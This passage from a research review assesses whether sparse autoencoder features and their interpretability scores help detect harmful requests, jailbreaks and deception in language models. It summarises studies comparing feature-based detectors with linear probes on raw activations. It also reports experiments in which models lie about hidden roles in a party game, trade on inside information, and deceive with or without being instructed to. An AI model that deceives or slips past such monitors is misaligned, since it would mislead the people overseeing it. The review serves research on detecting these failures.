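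Chanin also checked whether the tests agree with one another. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.44 for four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 for four similar ones that differed in a single setting. The choice between similar SAEs would therefore depend largely on which test a researcher used.

Noise like this complicates any study that correlates a score with a use. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the shares of variation in the two measures that reflect real differences, then for an ordinary correlation

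$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

If both shares were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as 0.3. Auto-interpretability averages vary less between runs than most of the tests Chanin audited. Rerunning the score on one SAE with new random draws gave a standard deviation of 0.004, and he calculates that two SAEs must differ by about 0.016 before they can be distinguished with a single run of each. But the benchmark samples 1,000 features by default, while Wang and colleagues averaged over 100. If the noise comes mostly from which features are sampled, their threshold would be about 0.05. Chanin couldn't check auto-interpretability against ground truth, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

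So the true correlation between interpretability and steering could be stronger than 0.298. But anyone choosing an SAE has only the noisy score, so the observed correlation is the right one to use for that choice.

### Deleting features from image models

The best evidence for monosemanticity comes from images. Filus and Pokuciński consider it functionally important, and credit Härle and colleagues with showing that it helps researchers make targeted changes to a model's behaviour. In their own experiment, Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs on each of three image models. They trained a linear classifier on each SAE's features to sort pictures into 100 classes. They then deleted the features the classifier relied on most for a given class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell.

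SAEs with higher average monosemanticity lost more accuracy. These are the correlations between an SAE's average score and the drop:

| Image model | Tversky, 1 feature deleted | MS, 1 feature deleted | Tversky, 32 deleted | MS, 32 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| CLIP | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| BLIP2 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Apart from the two for CLIP with 32 deletions, these figures point to a stronger link than the overall tau of 0.298 for steering. That tau would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.45 if the scores were normally distributed. Filus and Pokuciński attribute the CLIP exception partly to less accurate classifiers.

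The deletion test also provides some evidence about detection, which steering doesn't. Deleting a feature can change the classifier's answer only on pictures where the feature was active. If deleting one feature lowers accuracy on pictures of a class by 40 percentage points, the feature must have been active on at least 40% of them. A large drop therefore implies reasonable sensitivity, and the correlations suggest that when an SAE's features are more coherent, they also cover more of a class.

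But sparsity may explain much of this link. The correlations pool SAEs with 10, 32 or 64 active features. When only ten are active, each carries more of the information about a picture, so deleting one does more damage regardless of what it means. The Tversky score also tends to be higher when fewer features are active. Two pictures that share only the feature being scored get 1/19 if each has ten active features, and 1/127 if each has 64. This arithmetic can't fully explain the link, because it doesn't apply to MS, which correlated with the drop about as well. The pooled figures don't show how much of the link would remain among SAEs of equal sparsity, but in Wang and colleagues' data, matching for sparsity removed nearly half of it.

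The classes were also ordinary ones with plenty of examples each, and pictures of them tend to have regular surroundings, which deception lacks.

### A lower score and a better probe

Only one of these comparisons involves a safety task. Smith and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They suspected that their existing SAEs had been trained on too little real chat, so they trained the SAEs further on conversations. In some versions, they first reset a fraction of the features to random values so that these could learn concepts specific to chat.

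Further training improved sparse probes for harmful intent with or without the reset, but with the reset, auto-interpretability scores could fall below those of the original SAEs. In those cases, someone choosing by score would have kept the original SAEs, even though they were worse for detecting harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues interpret this result cautiously. They suggest that the new features had less training than the ones they replaced, and that many of the old features raised the average score without being useful for this task. They also point out that auto-interpretability scores depend heavily on the text used to measure them. They didn't calculate a correlation, and they compared only a handful of SAEs. The result is a counterexample to the idea that a better score means a better detector, but it doesn't show how common such cases are.

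Their second explanation applies to the other studies too, because an SAE's average score hardly reflects the few features an auditor cares about. Suppose 20 of an SAE's 16,000 features relate to harmful requests. If those 20 went from an auto-interpretability score of 0.6 to a perfect 1.0, the SAE's average would rise by 0.0005, about a thirtieth of the smallest difference that Chanin considers reliable.

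An auditor also can't use a correlation across SAEs to choose between features within one SAE. For example, one SAE might have two deception features, one scoring 0.7 with a sensitivity of 50% and the other scoring 0.9 with a sensitivity of 30%. A second SAE might have two that score 0.8 and 1.0, with sensitivities of 80% and 60%. The second SAE has a higher average score and a higher average sensitivity, but within each SAE the feature with the higher score catches fewer cases of deception.

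### The study that would settle it

None of these studies relates a single feature's monosemanticity score to how well that feature detects deception, backdoors or harmful requests. The closest result is from Tian and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.24 between auto-interpretability and sensitivity. They tested ordinary features, using texts similar to those that already activate them.

The missing study wouldn't need any new methods. Researchers would collect labelled examples of perhaps 20 dangerous behaviours, along with harmless text that resembles them. For each behaviour they would list candidate features from several SAEs, chosen by their descriptions before anyone had seen how well they detect it. They would set each feature's threshold so that it fired on, say, 0.1% of the harmless examples, and record which true cases it caught. If $s_{ib}$ is the chance that feature $i$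 fires on a true case of behaviour $b$, a suitable regression would be

$$\log\frac{s_{ib}}{1-s_{ib}} = \alpha_b + \beta M_i + \gamma \log p_i + \delta R_{ib} + u_{k(i)}$$

Here $M_i$ is the feature's monosemanticity score, $p_i$ is how often the feature fires on ordinary text, and $R_{ib}$ is how closely its description matches the behaviour, as rated by people who haven't seen the results. The term $\alpha_b$ accounts for some behaviours being harder to detect than others, and $u_{k(i)}$ accounts for differences between the SAEs that the features come from, including sparsity, size and design.

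The number of interest, $\beta$, measures how the odds of catching a case change with monosemanticity score among features from the same SAE that look equally relevant to the same behaviour and fire equally often. If $\beta$ were 5, raising the score from 0.8 to 0.9 would multiply those odds by 1.65, so a sensitivity of 40% would rise to 52%.

The study would need to choose candidate features carefully. If it included every feature in an SAE, nearly all of them would be irrelevant to the behaviour and would miss almost every instance of it, whatever their score. If it included only features already known to detect the behaviour well, their performance would vary too little to test whether scores predict it.

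Noise would also be a problem, since van der Ben and colleagues found that at most 18% of the variation in single features' detection scores was stable from one draw of examples to the next. With one score per feature, the estimate of $\beta$ would shrink to roughly a fifth of its true value, or less, and a real effect could easily look like nothing. Averaging $n$ independent runs raises the stable share from $r$ to

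$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $r$ at 0.18, it takes 14 runs per feature to reach a reliability of 0.75, which counts as good. That is practical for a few hundred candidates but not for millions of features.

Even a clearly positive $\beta$ might be too small to be useful. To check, the researchers could compare the sensitivity of three candidates for each behaviour on new cases: the one with the highest score, the one that did best on 20 labelled examples, and one picked at random. If choosing by labelled examples gave better features than choosing by score, an auditor who had such examples would have no reason to consult the score. The score could still help an auditor who had none, if choosing by score gave better features than choosing at random.

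## Do features catch harmful requests as well as simpler detectors?

In most comparisons, a linear probe on a model's raw activations recognises harmful requests better than a classifier built from SAE features, although the SAE classifier did better in a few. Harmful requests are an easy case for any detector because researchers can collect thousands of labelled examples.

### The Google DeepMind study

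Smith and colleagues chose this task partly because they thought a classifier limited to a few meaningful features might handle unfamiliar prompts better than a linear probe. A linear probe can use any pattern that separates its training examples, including accidental ones, while a classifier restricted to those features has less opportunity to do so.

They used activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public set of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the harmful prompts harder to recognise, the team added jailbreaks to some of them. A jailbreak is wording meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. These prompts still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked. To make the harmless prompts harder to recognise, the team placed dangerous text inside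 harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two jailbreaks and two harmless tasks that were not used in training.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the final test. No single feature matched it, even on the training data. Sparse probes with 5 to 20 features did almost as well as the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompt, but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

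Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes can use everything the SAE retains, so if they do worse than probes trained on the original activations, the SAE has dropped or distorted useful information.

| SAE | AUROC lost on training prompts | On new prompts of the same kinds | On unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
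| Trained further on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 means that a random harmless prompt outscores a random harmful one about 5% of the time, instead of 0.1%. The losses are tiny on the kinds of prompt used in training, so the reconstructions evidently kept enough cues to separate harmful from harmless prompts there, but those cues were less reliable on other kinds.

The team offers four possible explanations for the weakness of sparse probes:

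- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts, but not cleanly.
- It may lack features for some of the relevant directions.
- It may represent accidental cues as well as it represents genuine ones, so that a limit on the number of features does nothing to favour the genuine ones.

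Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes. The reconstruction losses suggest that the SAE misses or distorts some directions, because they appear even when the probe can use every feature. Better SAEs might fix that, but they wouldn't help if the model has no compact representation of harmful intent. A commenter under the post suggested that the SAE may have found the model's own, slightly different notion of harm. The commenter thought a fairer test would be to predict what the model does, such as whether it refuses. The model's notion would interest an auditor studying how it makes decisions, but an auditor who wants to catch harmful requests still needs a detector that follows the human definition.

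### Does the result hold more widely?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison, using 113 datasets on subjects from grammar to newspaper headlines. They tested whether having SAE probes to choose from, in addition to five conventional methods, would improve results. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data.

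With plenty of training data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. Average test performance fell slightly, so the selected SAE probes did a little worse, on average, than the methods they replaced. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that they thought would favour features:

| Difficulty | Range tested |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples |
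| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples in the target class |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped |
| Changed test prompts | 8 datasets, with changes such as translation |

SAE probes brought no average improvement under any of these conditions. The results for scarce and unbalanced data matter most for auditing rare behaviour.

A consistent feature can mislead, as a test for the phrase "living room" showed. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on prompts translated into French, and it did not fire on the French phrase itself.

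Few of those datasets concern safety. For jailbreaks in particular, Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (2026), introduces SAEGuardBench, which compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models. Linear probes on raw activations won on every model:

| Model | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
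| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The gap remained when Rahman tried other layers, larger SAEs and more flexible classifiers. But the score of 0.477 is worse than guessing, which may reflect something about that SAE or test rather than a general weakness of features.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, got a much better result from features on the same size of Llama model. He collected 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, including attempts to hijack AI agents through the documents they read. He trained each classifier with one whole dataset left out and tested it on that dataset. Llama-3.1-8B's features reached an AUROC of 0.838, still behind the 0.912 of its raw activations. Accuracy, however, favoured features on one of three models:

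| Model | Accuracy, raw activations | Accuracy, SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |

Fomin concludes that the advantage of raw activations depends on the model. But the Gemma result is weaker evidence for features than it looks, because accuracy depends on where the researcher sets the alarm threshold. Fomin reports an AUROC of 0.920 for Gemma's raw activations, slightly better than Llama's, so the raw probe ranked Gemma's prompts well. Its low accuracy probably comes from a badly placed threshold.

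### What the SAE throws away

Rahman blames the training objective. It mostly rewards an SAE for reconstructing the directions along which activations vary most, but safe and unsafe prompts may differ along a direction where activations vary little.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first depends on the topic and has a variance of 100. The second is +1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one, so with equal numbers of each it has a variance of 1. An SAE that reconstructs the first coordinate perfectly and ignores the second explains 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance. If topic is independent of harm, a detector that uses the reconstruction will have an AUROC of 0.5, while a probe on the original activations will have 1.0.

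Rahman found a milder version of this in the activations that distinguish safe from unsafe prompts. One component accounted for 13% of the variance in the SAE's reconstruction but 58% in the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that a classifier trained only on an SAE's residual detected biology-related misuse about as well as one trained on features. They suggested a less worrying explanation, that the sparsity penalty makes every feature activate slightly too weakly, so a little of each feature's signal stays in the residual.

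Rahman's remedy, InterpGuard, uses a linear probe on raw activations to decide whether to flag a prompt, then uses the SAE to list the strongest features on flagged prompts for a human to read. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets unseen in training, and 98% of harmful prompts had a safety-related feature among their top ten.

This is a sensible arrangement, but the features describe the prompt, not the probe's decision. If the probe flagged a prompt because of a signal that the SAE discards, no feature can reveal that. The 98% figure also covers only harmful prompts. If many harmless prompts also have a safety-related feature in their top ten, seeing one won't help a reviewer recognise false alarms.

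### Where features have done better

Anthropic's work on biology-related misuse is the best-known case in which features outperformed simpler detectors. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on features to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. They used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling) rather than its activation at the last token only, so a feature that fires on one dangerous phrase early in a long message still counts.

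With max-pooling, features matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on prompts written by a language model. On prompts written by people, raw activations from Claude 3 Sonnet were slightly ahead. Features had their clearest advantage on prompts that the researchers had translated into other languages or encoded, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations. This is the opposite of the "living room" result. The SAE that reached 0.96 had trained on text that was 90% biology, and the researchers found that extra biology text improved features on most of their datasets. They call the work preliminary and still consider raw activations a strong baseline.

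Kantamneni and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the features' advantage: it comes from a single task, and the baseline may have been too weak. Max-pooling, which takes the maximum value over a prompt, suits features because each has its own meaning, whereas a single raw activation usually has none, so its maximum isn't very informative. In their tests, max-pooling raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes did best from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a stronger baseline, a probe on raw activations that learns which tokens to weigh most heavily.

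A later success came from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for personal data, such as names and addresses, in English and Japanese messages to an AI agent. Privacy rules meant the detector had to be trained on artificial messages but work on real ones. On the real messages, SAE probes missed less personal data than any of the probes on raw activations, including those that learned how much weight to give each token. A small text classifier fine-tuned for the task did as well as the SAE probes on one measure and better on another.

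Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier studies. The change from artificial to real messages was probably larger than the shifts in those studies, and the detector had to label individual tokens instead of whole prompts. The SAE was also smaller relative to the model, which may have reduced feature splitting. The case has little to do with dangerous requests, but it shows that a linear probe doesn't always perform best on unfamiliar data. Results were also mixed in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, which tested whether features can be used to identify answerable questions. Probes on raw activations did better within each subject area, while features transferred inconsistently to new areas.

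### How good is the simpler detector?

The linear probe scored 0.999 in the Google DeepMind study, but other tests suggest that it is less reliable on datasets it wasn't trained on. In Fomin's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.997 on new prompts from the training datasets and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. When Fomin left out HarmBench, the probe caught only 43% of HarmBench's harmful requests at the default threshold, and the classifier that used features caught 36%.

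A probe can also flag harmless prompts because they contain alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on 450 prompts in which harmless questions deliberately contain such words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?", and tested them on prompts from other collections. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Depending on the model, their AUROC was only 0.03 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that used just the text.

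The Google DeepMind test also included harmless prompts that sound toxic, and its probe handled them far better. One likely reason is that Smith and colleagues had nine times as many training examples, including many in which dangerous text appears in a harmless task. If a probe performs poorly, an auditor should therefore first collect harder training examples. The resulting probe may still work after developers update the model. When Tsatsos applied his probes unchanged to newer models built from the same base models, their AUROC never fell by more than 0.015.

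### Features as a check on the data

Features proved more useful for finding faults in the data than for detecting harmful requests. Early in their project, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to fire on question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running the main experiment. This also helped the linear probe, which could no longer use question marks to identify harmless prompts, so its better performance was partly due to the SAE.

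Bricken and colleagues found something similar in their biology data. Their feature-based classifier treated a feature for document formatting as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless, because formatting instructions happened to appear mostly in harmless training examples. The classifier trained on raw activations relied on the same cue, but the researchers would have had trouble seeing this in its weights.

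Ordinary probes can also find such faults. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated human text from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers later detected the same fault by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and reading what activated it most. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post by the two lead authors, says that features made this kind of work considerably easier in practice, and that an ordinary probe could miss an accidental cue that is only the second or third most important.

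Monosemanticity is useful here because a person has to recognise what a feature responds to. But reading a feature's examples isn't enough to label it as accidental. Fomin checked the 50 features that mattered most to his Llama classifier and found 14 whose weight shrank by at least half, or changed sign, when he removed one of the datasets from training. Six of these fired noticeably more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they would have looked like genuine signs of an attack. The count depends on the threshold he chose, and removing all 14 hardly changed the classifier's performance.

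### Does losing to a probe discredit monosemanticity scores?

None of the comparisons between features and probes tests a monosemanticity score. They compare an SAE's features, as a group, with raw activations, whereas a score is supposed to distinguish better features from worse ones. Suppose a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.99, one feature has a monosemanticity score of 0.9 and an AUROC of 0.95, and another has a score of 0.6 and an AUROC of 0.80. The probe outperforms both features, and the feature with the higher score is the better detector. If the features' AUROCs were swapped, the probe would still outperform both, but the feature with the higher score would be the worse detector.

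A commenter on the post by Kantamneni and Engels argued that even an ideal SAE might do worse than a simpler detector, because the category a researcher wants to detect may be a mixture of many of the model's concepts, and a sparse probe, unlike an ordinary one, can't combine as many signals as it needs. Someone replied that the results do matter little to a person who wants features only for discovery, but that an SAE is much less useful in practice if it captures the model's concepts and misses the ones people care about.

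The comparisons show that a detector can work well without monosemantic inputs. Raw activations are the polysemantic numbers that SAEs were meant to replace, yet a weighted sum of them detects harmful requests very well. Monosemanticity helps more when a detector can use only a few numbers, as a small decision tree does. Bricken and colleagues found that trees built from features did better than trees built from raw activations, though both did worse than weighted sums.

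Evidence about the scores has to come from comparing features or SAEs with one another. Some of the Google DeepMind team's retrained SAEs, for example, detected harmful intent better despite lower auto-interpretability. In *Safe-SAIL*, an Alibaba-led team (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also compared SAEs, to choose the one with the most features for pornography, politics, violence and terrorism without paying to have a language model describe every feature first.

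They wrote 10,000 pairs of prompts, in which the second version removes one dangerous concept and keeps everything else as similar as possible. In one pair, a news report about an armed attack becomes a report about a physical altercation. For feature $k$ and $n$ pairs, they calculate

$$\mathrm{freq}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{C,i}\,(1-Q_{D,i})$$

where $Q_{C,i}$ is 1 if the feature fires on the version with the concept, and $Q_{D,i}$ is 1 if it fires on the version without it. If a feature fires on the dangerous version in 40 of 100 pairs, and on both versions in 5 of those, its value is 0.35. Unlike a consistency score, this measure falls whenever a feature misses a true case.

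The team applied it to six SAEs trained on one layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. They then searched each SAE for safety features and scored the descriptions of those features by simulation:

| Active features | Reconstruction error | Features with freq above 0.25 | Safety features found | Average description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 | 0.367 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 | 0.294 |
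| 200, at another point in the layer | 0.0858 | 120 | 505 | 0.341 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 | 0.308 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 | 0.378 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 | – |

The new measure predicted the number of safety features well, and the SAE it ranked first had the most. Among the five SAEs that had any safety features, those with fewer always had higher description scores, so an auditor who chose by description score would have got 264 safety features instead of 1,160. The SAE with by far the lowest reconstruction error had no safety features.

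Five SAEs are a small sample, and averaging may partly explain the reversal. An SAE with many safety features probably includes more vague ones, which lower its average without making its best features worse. The count also doesn't measure detection. To qualify, a feature needed a precision above 75% on the paired prompts but a sensitivity of only 20%, so it could miss almost four in five cases and still enter the database. Weng and colleagues set the sensitivity threshold low because, in their experience, a safety feature typically covers one narrow part of a subject and has high precision and low sensitivity.

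The method suits an auditor who wants to see in detail how a model represents a dangerous subject. But it requires thousands of labelled prompts, which the auditor could also use to train a linear probe.

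## Do features labelled as deception fire when a model deceives?

In the most direct test so far, most features labelled as deception did not fire when a model lied. The test was small and did not establish whether the features, their labels or the SAE were at fault.

### Text about lies and text that is a lie

A feature that fires on text about lying, such as summaries of spy films, is easy to recognise from its activating texts, but it may not help catch a model's own lies. Suppose another feature tracks the model's own deception, firing whenever the model tells a user something that its activations represent as false. Its activating texts might include "all the tests passed", "your parcel left on Tuesday" and "I have no record of that meeting". A reader couldn't tell that these were lies without knowing, for example, that a test had failed or that the parcel was still in the warehouse.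 Someone labelling the feature from its texts alone would probably call it "routine statements" or fail to find a label.

The usual way of finding activating texts makes this harder, because researchers mostly run the model over web text that other people wrote. The model is only predicting that text, not communicating with anyone, so a feature for its own deceptions might hardly fire there. The features labelled "deception" are therefore likely to represent the topic of deception rather than the model's own deceptions.

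A signal can also respond to lies that the model reads but does not tell. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed records of tasks through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained linear probes on its activations. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 on records of tasks that Gemini had carried out, where Gemini did the falsifying and GLM only processed the record. The probe caught 57% of the falsifying runs at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 19% at 1%. An auditor could use such a detector, but it may miss lies that the reading model cannot recognise.

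The names of probes can mislead too. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that developers present some probes as deception probes but in effect train them to detect lies. A model can deceive someone without stating anything false.

### Lying in a party game

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, adapted Secret Hitler, a party game with hidden roles. The model receives a made-up record of five rounds and part of a sixth. The model is secretly the Fascist Leader and wins if the other players elect it president. They have nominated it, and two of them demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them and the new president can pardon offenders. The answer is easy to mark because the model either admits its role or lies about it.

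All 38 models in the study lied at least once. Grok 3 lied least, in two of ten trials.

The researchers then examined Gemma 2 with a Gemma Scope SAE of about 16,000 features. They searched the features' automatic labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation", and checked whether the matching features fired on the lies. Four of them failed to fire on most examples: "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

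These labels seem to describe topics. In one of its speeches, Gemma insists that it is a Liberal who believes in open governance, and a feature for text about deception would not be expected to fire on that. But the prompt introduces "a game of trust, deception, and dangerous elections". If the researchers measured the features over the whole transcript, the "deception and betrayal" feature did not fire even on text about deception, and its label is probably too broad.

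The secrecy feature hasn't been shown to detect deception either. Every role in the game is hidden, so the feature might fire just as reliably when a model answers honestly. The result includes no comparison with honest answers.

The same features also did not activate on selected lies about insider trading from an earlier study. This adds little evidence about whether they activate when Gemma itself deceives, because GPT-4 wrote the lies and Gemma was only processing the text.

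### Turning the features up and down

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying by steering Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from Goodfire, using a version of the game about snails and slugs. They adjusted more than 100 features, many with labels about deception, on a scale from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (as strong as possible). Llama kept claiming to be a Snail. It lied with the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to −1 and also with it set to +1. Suppressing features for bananas did keep the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool itself worked.

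This failure may not be separate evidence. Suppressing an inactive feature changes nothing, so if Llama's deception features were as inactive as Gemma's, we would expect the lies to continue. Even if they were active, suppressing one at a time might leave others that have the same effect.

There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise would not. Templeton and colleagues saw a similar effect when they turned up a secrecy feature in Claude. The oddest case was "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", which at full strength produced admissions of guilt that resembled public apologies, an effect that would be hard to predict from the label.

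### Ignoring the labels

The study's more encouraging result came from a different task and did not depend on labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information. They sorted the responses into those that made the trade ("engagement"), those that found a trade without making it, and refusals, which were the most common. They then ranked features by how much their average activation differed between engagement and refusal:

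$$\Delta_i = \left|\,\bar f_i^{\text{ engagement}} - \bar f_i^{\text{ refusal}}\,\right|$$

Plots of the activations showed the two groups in separate clusters, with SAEs for both an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model.

But the groups differ in whether the model traded, and a model can trade illegally without lying to anyone. The top features from the smaller SAE may have detected a trade order rather than deception. They were labelled "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order contains a quantity, which a refusal usually doesn't.

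Large differences could also arise by chance, because each SAE had about 65,000 features. If the features were independent and their differences normally distributed, the largest difference would exceed four standard errors even if engagement and refusal had no effect on any feature. A convincing result would require choosing features using some of the responses and testing them on the rest.

DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They had no computing budget, ran 2 to 30 trials per model, and lost some records when a hosting service closed. They acknowledge that the prompt tells the model to "play this game ruthlessly to win", so the lies are not spontaneous. A model playing a part in a game may not internally represent its answer as deceiving anyone.

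They suggest that the automatic labels may be inaccurate, and their data can't rule this out. In the game, they searched for features by label, so they would have missed a feature that fired on every lie but was labelled "first-person claims".

### Features that respond to an instruction to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) searched for features by activation instead of by label, and found some that separate their prompt conditions almost perfectly. They gave two models factual statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and asked them to answer "True" or "False". They used three prompts: one instructing the model to be honest, one instructing it to be dishonest and answer incorrectly, and one that didn't mention honesty. They recorded the activations at the last token before the answer and looked for the features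 whose average activation changed most between the honest and dishonest prompts.

At two of the three layers shown for Llama 3.1 8B, the most responsive feature was active almost only under one prompt, the honest one at layer 16 and the dishonest one at layer 32. This held on a varied set of claims for which a simple two-dimensional plot of the raw activations did not separate true statements from false ones.

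So single features can separate these two conditions. But the conditions use different instructions, so a feature that fired on the idea of a "dishonest AI assistant" would separate them whether or not the model then lied. Long and colleagues recognise that their prompts openly tell the model to lie, and they did not test the effect of changing the features.

Their results include cases that could help show whether the layer 32 feature responds to the instruction or to the lie itself. On the varied claims, Llama was right 77% of the time under the honest prompt and 30% of the time under the dishonest one. If it had reversed every answer, it would have been right only 23% of the time, so it gave the same answer under both prompts on at least 7% of the claims. If the feature also fired on those claims under the dishonest prompt, it responds to the instruction.

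A forum post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, examines deceptive behaviour more directly by comparing responses in which a deliberately deceptive model conceals something with responses in which it confesses. Forty-three features differed between the two after a strict correction for testing many features. The difference appeared only in activations from the model's own responses, and averaging over the whole conversation hid it. Some of the features came from the deceptive training, while others reflected ordinary language patterns that the training had strengthened.

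### When raw activations do no better

An SAE might also lose the information that distinguishes lies from honest responses. *Beyond Liars' Bench* tests this on Gemma 2 27B by training the same kinds of probe on raw activations and on all 131,072 features of an SAE at the same layer. The probes were trained on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a set of honest and deceptive chat responses. The test lies came from Liars' Bench, which collects several kinds of lies told by openly released models.

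The table gives AUROCs for an ordinary linear probe trained on DolusChat, and for a reference probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half:

| Kind of lie | DolusChat, raw | DolusChat, SAE | Same test set, raw | Same test set, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
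| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Features did about as well as raw activations, so this SAE seems to have kept most of the usable signal. Changing the training data made far more difference than switching from raw activations to features. Part of the improvement on the right may come from the reference probes reading the activations after a follow-up question rather than during the answer. Those probes may also have learned quirks of each test set.

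Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the follow-up method. Researchers ask the model whether its last response was deceptive, fill in the answer "No", and train a probe on the activations at that point. Apollo reported that the probe separated deceptive responses from ordinary ones nearly perfectly. Probes trained on DolusChat with the same method had AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.58 on raw activations and 0.41 to 0.56 on features.

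An AUROC of 0.35 is worse than guessing. In Mistral Small, the other model tested, it was as low as 0.13 for lies about hazardous knowledge, which means the probe scored an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie 87% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to respond to confident claims, since the honest answers in this test set are the ones in which the model claims knowledge.

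The comparison used one layer of one model, included no significance tests, and averaged activations over each response. Averaging may put features at a disadvantage. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that features beat raw activations when the highest value of each was used instead of the average, as Bricken and colleagues had found with bioweapons prompts. The probes could also combine every feature, so their results don't show whether any single feature detects lies.

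### Instructed and spontaneous lies

The choice of lies can make almost any detector look good. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, had two Llama models answer DolusChat prompts deceptively. The researchers usually added an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response", but sometimes the model deceived without one. They then measured how often a linear probe scored a deceptive response above a truthful response to the same prompt:

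| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 0.90–1.00 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Spontaneous lies, probe trained on the model's own responses | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Spontaneous lies, probe trained on existing responses | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Spontaneous lies in the test set | 271 of 2,979 | 122 of 2,928 |

At the threshold the researchers would use in practice, the detector flagged 9% of spontaneous lies from the smaller model and 2% from the larger one.

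This doesn't show in the larger model's overall AUROC of 0.98, because only 4% of its lies were spontaneous. A detector that recognised every instructed lie and guessed on the spontaneous ones would score 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98.

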